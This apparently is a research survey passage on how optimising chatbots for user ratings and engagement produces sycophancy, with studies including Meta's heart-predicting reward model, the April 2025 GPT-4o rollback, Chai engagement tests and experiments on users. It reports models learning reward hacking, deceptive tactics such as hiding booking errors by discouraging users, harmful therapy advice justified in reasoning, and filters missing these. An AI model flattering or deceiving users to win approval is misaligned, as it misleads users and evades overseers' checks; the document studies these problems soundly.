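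By GPT-4o's count, the share of the trained model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. With 1,024 products in the test set, that is three or four more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance, so the model didn't necessarily win people over by deceiving them. The increase was much clearer in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou report an increase in nine of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour that they compared.

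Liang and colleagues had 200 participants use the chatbot to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so participants relied on it for that information. A purchase that missed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

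| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but they rated it as highly as the other chatbot until they learned the outcome. A language model supplied all the training ratings, but real shoppers believed the same false claims because they couldn't see the features either. The participants didn't try the original model, so this test can't show how much of the harm came from training.

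A simulated user with limited information can reasonably represent a real person with the same limits. But real people may not reward encouragement to steal or take drugs as readily as the simulated users in the therapy setting did. Training on real users' reactions can also lead to reward hacking. Han and colleagues observed this when Meta's chatbot, trained on predicted heart reactions, learned to overuse affectionate goodbyes.

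### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. This may be because the examples covered general requests and didn't penalise the particular responses that vulnerable users rewarded.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried a general prompt, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected responses as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

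In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this tactic, even though it was shown the booking error and told that hiding errors was deceptive.

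Common safety tests would not have revealed the problem. The trained chatbots' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they didn't change. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores without making the therapy advice safer. To find the harm, a developer would have to test the chatbot on conversations like those in training, including some with vulnerable users.

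Reading the therapy chatbot's reasoning might not reveal why it gave harmful advice either. When it was prompted to reason in writing before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It had not reasoned in writing during training, so the ratings changed its justifications without directly rewarding them.

### Changing the rating or the prompt

An easier fix is to change the scorer's input. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 preference model scored the responses. The model then chose less sycophantic responses, but the gain was limited on misconceptions. To test these, a second model instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest ones, the preference model without the added request picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A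 scorer that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies in those cases corrected the user. The request closed only a small part of that gap.

Liang and colleagues' method of collecting ratings after a simulated outcome addresses the cause more directly, since a false promise no longer gets a good rating. The benefits extended beyond shopping: the method raised the model's average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly to 0.43. But the outcome is easy to simulate when a table lists every product's features. Simulating what happens to the tenant in the invented example would require predicting how her landlord and a court will respond.

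Developers can also instruct a model not to be sycophantic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested this on questions that took the user's opinion for granted. The instruction made a Llama model agree with users more often, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed more than they would have without it. A prompt that had the models reason about the opposite assumption worked better and still let them respond to real evidence.

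Overcorrection matters because users often know things that the model doesn't. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if the model also stops learning from what they say. If the tenant adds that she has already sent written notice and deposited her rent with the court, the chatbot should change its advice.

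## Live deployments that optimised for reactions and engagement

Companies that run chatbots and video feeds can use A/B tests to measure how often real people reward a flattering response or come back for another, which experiments with simulated users can't show. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports.

### Meta's prediction of hearts

Han and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). They chose hearts as the signal partly because they seemed to correlate with continued use. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted messages on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

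The analysis controlled for how many messages people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but it wasn't an experiment. Someone who wants company may give more hearts and also return more often, whatever the chatbot writes. The relation between hearts and retention is also too weak for the gains in the study to matter much. The largest gain took hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of their staying by only about 0.02%. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention.

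The predictor, P[Love], is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the response, and estimates the chance that the user will give the response a heart. On conversations that took place after its training data ended, it scored a random response with a heart above a random one without 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy probably comes from recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts are more common in emotional exchanges, recommendations and personal writing. That doesn't help to choose between two drafts for the same user.

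Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on separate conversations can rank responses to the same prompt. They took a public Anthropic dataset of response pairs, deleted one response from each pair, and labelled the other as good or bad. A classifier trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs. The test was favourable because the labels came from people who had compared two responses to the same prompt, whereas a user's heart reaction can also depend on their mood or on an earlier part of the conversation.

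Before using P[Love] in training, the researchers tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts. They averaged each version's score over the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in how often live users gave hearts. This gave the correlation of 0.95, although averaging alone can produce a high correlation across models. They suggest blocking the release of any version that scores lower, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because P[Love] mainly measures positive tone.

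They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training for all three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both derived from expert annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] differed between versions, at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
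|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in average P[Love] score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In both cases hearts rose less than the score did. Chance could explain the differences, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two gains run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. These intervals may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many. With a correction for this, the interval for the smaller gain might include zero.

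Han and colleagues describe the losses of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. A formula of the kind Sharma and colleagues used can convert the difference between two scores into the chance that annotators prefer one response to the other. By this formula, annotators would prefer the original version's response in roughly 56% of pairs for the drop of 0.25, and in roughly 52% for the drop of 0.07.

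The researchers had found that helpfulness and P[Love] generally rose together, but giving P[Love] more weight made the model less helpful. They explain that the total amount of optimisation is fixed, so optimising more for one score leaves less for the others. Training can also make responses warmer without making them more helpful, even if the two usually go together.

### Needless goodbyes

The most visible effect of the training was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Length hardly changed. The model with the highest weight on P[Love] also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell, and it did the same for each further message. The moderate version also used "bye" more often, but Han and colleagues did not see it repeat farewells in this way. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

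People often use a heart to end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart in the training data. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot then said goodbye in conversations that weren't ending.

But the goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" earns twice as many hearts as an average one, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone. A developer who removed the goodbyes would therefore fix the obvious problem but leave most of the training's effect in place.

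Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship. In these conversations, a kind tone may be much of what the user wants, but the user may also be lonely or upset, and a heart doesn't show whether the exchange did any good. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. It probably wouldn't have scored Draft A in the invented example lower for its bad legal advice.

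P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward. Peng and colleagues had more success with a similar problem by correcting the labels of justified refusals instead of removing those examples.

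Han and colleagues dealt with reward hacking by trying several weights and choosing a moderate one. They also propose, but haven't tested, rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the response also has a high helpfulness score. This would avoid rewarding abrupt goodbyes but could still reward a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

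OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of training. The longer account, published on 2 May, adds that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on that feedback.

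OpenAI was more cautious about the cause than many summaries of its account suggest. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback, in this case the thumbs data, can sometimes favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

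Two explanations fit this description. Users may have given more thumbs-up to agreeable responses, so that the new reward directly taught the model to agree. Or the new reward may have mattered mainly because it weakened the primary one's influence, in which case adding a different reward might have done similar damage. OpenAI could test this by training the same update without the thumbs reward, but its account includes no such comparison and doesn't give the reward weights. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states more firmly that OpenAI put heavier weights on satisfaction metrics and optimised for immediate gratification. That may be right, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs reward contributed.

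It is easier to explain why OpenAI missed the problem before release. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy in this round of testing. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

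The A/B test was a weak check on this update because the test and the training both relied on user approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two responses, and usage. If training on thumbs had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with users, a test that counted thumbs would have recorded this fault as an improvement. User approval also influenced the decision to release the update, and the only evidence from a different source was the testers' unease.

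OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence for them is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would also change how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't say how it would measure this.

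### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations typical of ChatGPT and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

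The live result matters most because it shows that sycophancy also fell outside the test conversations. But OpenAI called it preliminary and didn't publish the underlying rates, so the drop could have been from 20% of responses to 6% or from 2% to 0.6%. OpenAI also didn't say in the card whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If it did, some of the apparent improvement may be flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

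GPT-5 included a router that decided which model answered each message. OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

Later reports focus more on emotional reliance. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default ChatGPT models released in August 2026, has no separate sycophancy test, but it includes tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy behaviour over long conversations. In the conversations about emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI doesn't count this as a significant decline, and live experiments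 showed no increase in undesirable responses of this kind.

Emotional reliance differs from sycophancy, since a model can praise a hopeless business plan without making anyone emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI may still test each version for sycophancy internally, as it promised, but the August report contains no sycophancy figure that outsiders can compare with those for GPT-5.

The same report also describes a safer way to use complaints. OpenAI built a test from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors in earlier models' responses, and used a model with web access to check new responses for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than its predecessor. Users' complaints determine only which questions are in the test, and the score depends on facts that the grader can look up. If a user complains about a correct answer, that adds a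 useless question to the test but doesn't train the model to give in to mistaken complaints.

### Longer conversations or returning users

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai set out to maximise engagement directly in an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues regard engagement and entertainment as the most important qualities of a social chatbot.

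Their chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model trained on novels, because training on ordinary conversation data had made it bland. It wrote four responses to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose which one to send. The researchers built reward models to predict different reactions and tested each one on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

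| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of responses users regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. One that avoided responses users would want to replace had about twice the effect on retention but barely lengthened conversations. The reported margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the second and third reward models may be equally good, but the difference between the first two is probably real.

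Asking for another response is a sign of dissatisfaction, so the result suggests that even a company that cares only about retention should not use conversation length as its main measure. A person may send ten messages because the conversation is absorbing or because the first nine replies were unhelpful. The study included no questions about how the app affected users, so it can't show whether those who returned were glad to or were neglecting other things.

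Predicted star ratings were less useful for lengthening conversations. The app asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a response would get at least two or at least three stars made conversations 9–10% longer, but one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. As in Cursor's editor, much of the benefit came from avoiding bad output.

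Choosing among more responses also lengthened conversations, by about 7% for eight responses instead of four and about 14% for 16. The selection formula for bell curves predicts the same pattern, in which each doubling adds slightly less than the one before. But every additional second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%, so a slow choice can cancel some of its own benefit. (The paper is an unfinished draft in which a few results still read "X%", and it is best to treat the smaller effects with caution.)

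### Longer replies and happier ones

Rewarding conversation length can also encourage bad behaviour, because people reply to provocation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) compared several such signals at Meta, using 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, an early public chatbot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's next reaction, had the chatbot write 20 responses, and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of that reaction.

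The classifiers were trained on data from real users, but paid workers judged the new responses and GPT-3.5 labelled the faults in those responses, so this was not a live test. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won by the new response minus the percentage won by the original chatbot's response.

| Response chosen to maximise the chance that the user… | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
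|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no selection | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Replies positively, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Replies with joy, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the largest share of controversial responses and did not improve quality. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial responses and led to better responses overall. The percentages appear to be based on about 200 responses per signal. With a sample that small, chance could explain the increase in unfriendly responses, and the rise in controversial ones is borderline. The fall in controversial responses with the joy signal is clearer.

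Optimising for happy replies is risky too. The tenant, for example, would reply more happily to Draft A than to Draft B. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day at work. Selecting for joy did not make the chatbot more sincere. GPT-3.5 labelled 22.5% of the selected responses insincere, compared with 20% of the original chatbot's. The workers were also judging small talk, where a pleasant reply is usually a good sign.

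Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had also wanted to predict how long the rest of a conversation would last. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that their classifiers reached at most about 60% accuracy on this, where guessing would give 50%. They could predict with 76% accuracy whether the next reply would have at least 20 words. They therefore dropped the longer-term signals. Han and colleagues likewise warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a response. Because immediate reactions are the easiest to predict, developers have a practical reason to optimise for them even if they care more about what happens later.

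### Precedents in video feeds

Developers of recommendation systems faced this choice before chatbot developers did, and some use predicted satisfaction. In 2021, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow described how the company asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valued watch time. Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and tests it on survey answers kept out of training. These predicted ratings are close to a predicted satisfaction score for a chatbot response.

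A company with enough users can also train on their actual reactions instead of predicted ones. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. One version of the recommendation model learned from a reward model's scores for videos the system might show. A second learned from what people did with videos they had seen, and a third learned from both.

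People spend longer on long videos even if they like them less, so before using viewing time as a reward, the team compared it with the same user's viewing times for videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a batch by this measure counted as successes, those with an explicit dislike counted as failures, and the rest had no effect.

| Change from the previous system, main app | Reward model | Real user signals | Both |
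|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Using real signals as the reward did slightly better on time spent in the app, which the team considers its most important measure, and using the reward model did much better on likes, comments and shares. Each version improved most on what it rewarded. The reward model combined several objectives, while the real signal was mainly viewing time, so the comparison doesn't settle whether predicted or actual reactions make a better reward.

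When the training used only reactions to videos chosen by the older system, comments on the main app fell by 5.0% and views by 0.9%. When it also included reactions to the new system's own choices, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%. This is probably because, in Gao and colleagues' theory, a score is least reliable for output unlike anything in its training data, and the newer reactions add such output to that data.

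The OneRec Team argues that using real signals avoids reward hacking, because the system has no reward model whose errors it could exploit. This removes the error in predicting people's reactions, but those reactions may still be a poor measure of how well a video served them. People may watch a video to the end and wish they hadn't. The team also had to correct for video length, which shows that training on real reactions can still reward the wrong feature.

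Some harms don't appear in individual reactions. In a separate test, the team sent all of a small group's requests to the new system. Likes, comments and shares rose sharply, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on a lighter version of it. The team calls this a critical challenge. A viewer who enjoys familiar videos has no reason to complain, but new creators lose their audience, and the platform may later run short of good videos to recommend.

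### What developers say they aim for

Chai's researchers say they want to maximise engagement, but developers of general assistants usually reject that goal. OpenAI has written that less time in ChatGPT can mean the product worked, though it also tracks whether people return. After the GPT-4o rollback, it acknowledged that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

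Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This standard concerns outcomes and is stricter than satisfaction, since a user may give a high rating to a habit they would like to break. However, the constitution describes intended behaviour and doesn't give measurements that would let an outsider check how well the models meet the standard.

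These commitments may cost money. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic also reduced engagement. If so, an A/B test that counted usage would have favoured the more sycophantic version. A company that wants to keep such a commitment has to decide in advance which measures take priority over engagement, because engagement figures will be available sooner and look more precise.

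The law leaves most decisions about optimising for reactions and engagement to companies. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet that test. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement that operators take steps against features that encourage more use, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. Neither the EU ban nor the California reminder requirement restricts which user reactions a company may train on.

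## Experiments and usage data on whether people benefit from what they like

Hearts, thumbs and return visits show what people like, but researchers need a second measurement, such as an exam result or what someone did after the conversation, to find out whether people benefit from it. Ratings and results agree best when users can see the result before they rate. A programmer can run code within seconds, but a student may have to wait for an exam, and someone who decides not to apologise to a friend may never learn what an apology would have changed.

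### Results that users can see

People rate a chatbot lower for bad results when they know about them. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study did so when their purchases turned out to be unsuitable. OpenHands users likewise gave somewhat higher ratings to coding sessions that included a code push.

Seeing a result doesn't help users much if they can't interpret it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Most didn't notice how the sycophancy affected the responses. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to factors such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. In interviews, many attributed the difference to their own prompting. One participant said the less sycophantic chatbot warned of more mistakes, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

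Another participant was sure that a model wasn't overfitting (memorising its training data instead of learning a general pattern), because it had only six input features. The chatbot disagreed, but the participant never accepted this and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it. The researchers present this as a case of relying too little on the chatbot. A predictor trained on that rating would learn to score the better advice lower.

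People can also become more confident as their answers get worse. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined. Participants answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

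The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so they can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. But they show why a user's confidence is a poor check on a response, since here it would have favored the wrong advice.

### Learning and exams

A student who uses AI for homework can see at once that the homework is done, but she can't easily see how much she has learned. Trials of AI tutoring can measure learning by giving students an exam without AI.

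*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys trials including one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with 839 Turkish high-school students. Some students practised mathematics with GPT-4, some with a version of GPT-4 prompted to act as a tutor and withhold direct answers, and some without AI. Bastani and colleagues found that plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

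The students misjudged these effects. Those who had used plain GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam. Student ratings of how much they had learned would have made both systems look better than they were.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) found a similar split between homework and exams in an experiment with 148 university students learning to write mathematical proofs. Access to an AI tutor significantly improved their homework but had no significant effect on their exams. In interviews, students praised the tutor for being easy to reach and meeting their needs, though some worried about relying on it too much. Frequent use of its general chatbot partly explained lower midterm scores among less confident students, while frequent use of its feedback on proofs was associated with higher final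 exam scores.

Other trials found gains in learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations on a 25-question exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Restricted access raised scores by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This result doesn't support a general rule that students learn more when the AI helps them less, as the Turkish trial might suggest.

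Student satisfaction and learning can also improve together. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) cites a trial in a Harvard physics course in which a carefully prompted AI tutor improved both performance and engagement. But it also notes that few trials have tested whether AI tutors work. In one evaluation, Google compared five systems by asking expert tutors which they preferred, without measuring what students learned.

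Google later took part in a trial that did measure learning. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at five British secondary schools received maths help by chat. For some of them, a model called LearnLM drafted the messages, and an expert tutor revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. These pupils later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. With so few pupils, part of that difference may be due to chance. Experts decided which messages the pupils received, and they could recognise when an explanation gave away too much, even if a pupil in a hurry might well have preferred it.

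### Advice about other people

Users can seldom check advice about a quarrel. The best-known experiments on such advice are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. A language model labelled the responses.

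| Messages | Number | Models affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people did | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about deception, lawbreaking or other harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% | – |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This is about the average of the three figures in the table, so the 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. If so, models affirmed the user in about 87% of responses to general requests for advice.

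In the Reddit comparison, the human figure is zero because the researchers selected posts whose writers people had judged to be at fault. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would have affirmed 50% of these writers. The result shows that models often missed faults that people agreed on, but a test for bias would also need posts whose writers were in the right. The general requests are better evidence that models lean towards the user. All 11 models are now old, and OpenAI has reported large reductions in sycophancy since GPT-4o.

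Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, 800 people chatted with an AI model about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how people who received affirming responses differed from the others, in points on seven-point scales.

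| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Trust also rose. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

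The third row of the table corresponds to *b*, the amount that flattery adds to a score in the model from the section on theory, and the second row is a rough guide to *c*, the harm flattery does. A perfect predictor of these ratings would have given higher scores to the responses that made people less willing to apologise. But the difference in ratings was fairly small, about half a point for real conflicts, and a response that disagreed with the user could make up the difference by being clearer or more useful.

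It is less certain that the affirming responses harmed anyone. The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so the difference between groups could come from affirmation making people more stubborn or from disapproval making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues' explanation for not including a neutral group is that people often read neutral responses as affirming. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and an apology isn't always the better outcome. Someone with a controlling partner, for example, may already apologise too much. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether people went on to apologise or whether apologising helped.

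A more machine-like tone didn't weaken the effect on people's judgement. Telling participants that the response came from an AI didn't weaken it either, although they trusted and liked a response more if they thought a person had written it.

Asking users whether a response was fair might not help either, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes three other experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

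### A chatbot that challenges the user

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people each chose a problem from their own love life or another relationship and discussed it with a default, an agreeing or a challenging chatbot. People liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

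The default chatbot, a popular model without special instructions, had about the same effects as the agreeing chatbot. This makes the comparison more relevant to real products than if it had included only chatbots with special instructions.

The participants' own reports are the only evidence that they learned more. As the reading tests showed, people can feel they understand a text without doing any better on a quiz. Longer messages are evidence of effort, but someone who feels attacked may also write more just to defend herself. *Search or Chat?* (2026), a study of debated topics, shows how researchers could check learning. It counted the new arguments people could give after using a chatbot or a search engine, and also asked how much they felt they had learned. Both measures were about equal for the two tools.

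Even so, Hall and Hart's result, like Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, suggests that developers should ask users what they gained from a response as well as whether they liked it. Users of the challenging chatbot liked it less but still credited it for what they had learned.

### When people act on the advice

Experiments rarely follow people until they act. Usage data sometimes shows what they did, because users return to the same conversation and describe what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They call a conversation *disempowering* if it moves the user towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values, so they mostly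 looked for the *potential* for these effects, such as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a plot against them or writes every message a user sends to a partner.

Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where results are hardest to check. The rate was under 1% in software development, where users can test the results.

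In a smaller number of conversations, the user's own messages indicated that the effect had occurred. The researchers found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations sampled (about 720) and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% (about 270). They regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never come back to tell the chatbot.

To see how users rated such conversations, they classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares their share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

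| What was distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The right-hand column is the most informative. People who had adopted a false belief still gave good ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most continued to believe. People who had sent messages written by Claude gave low ratings. They could see how the other person reacted, and some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

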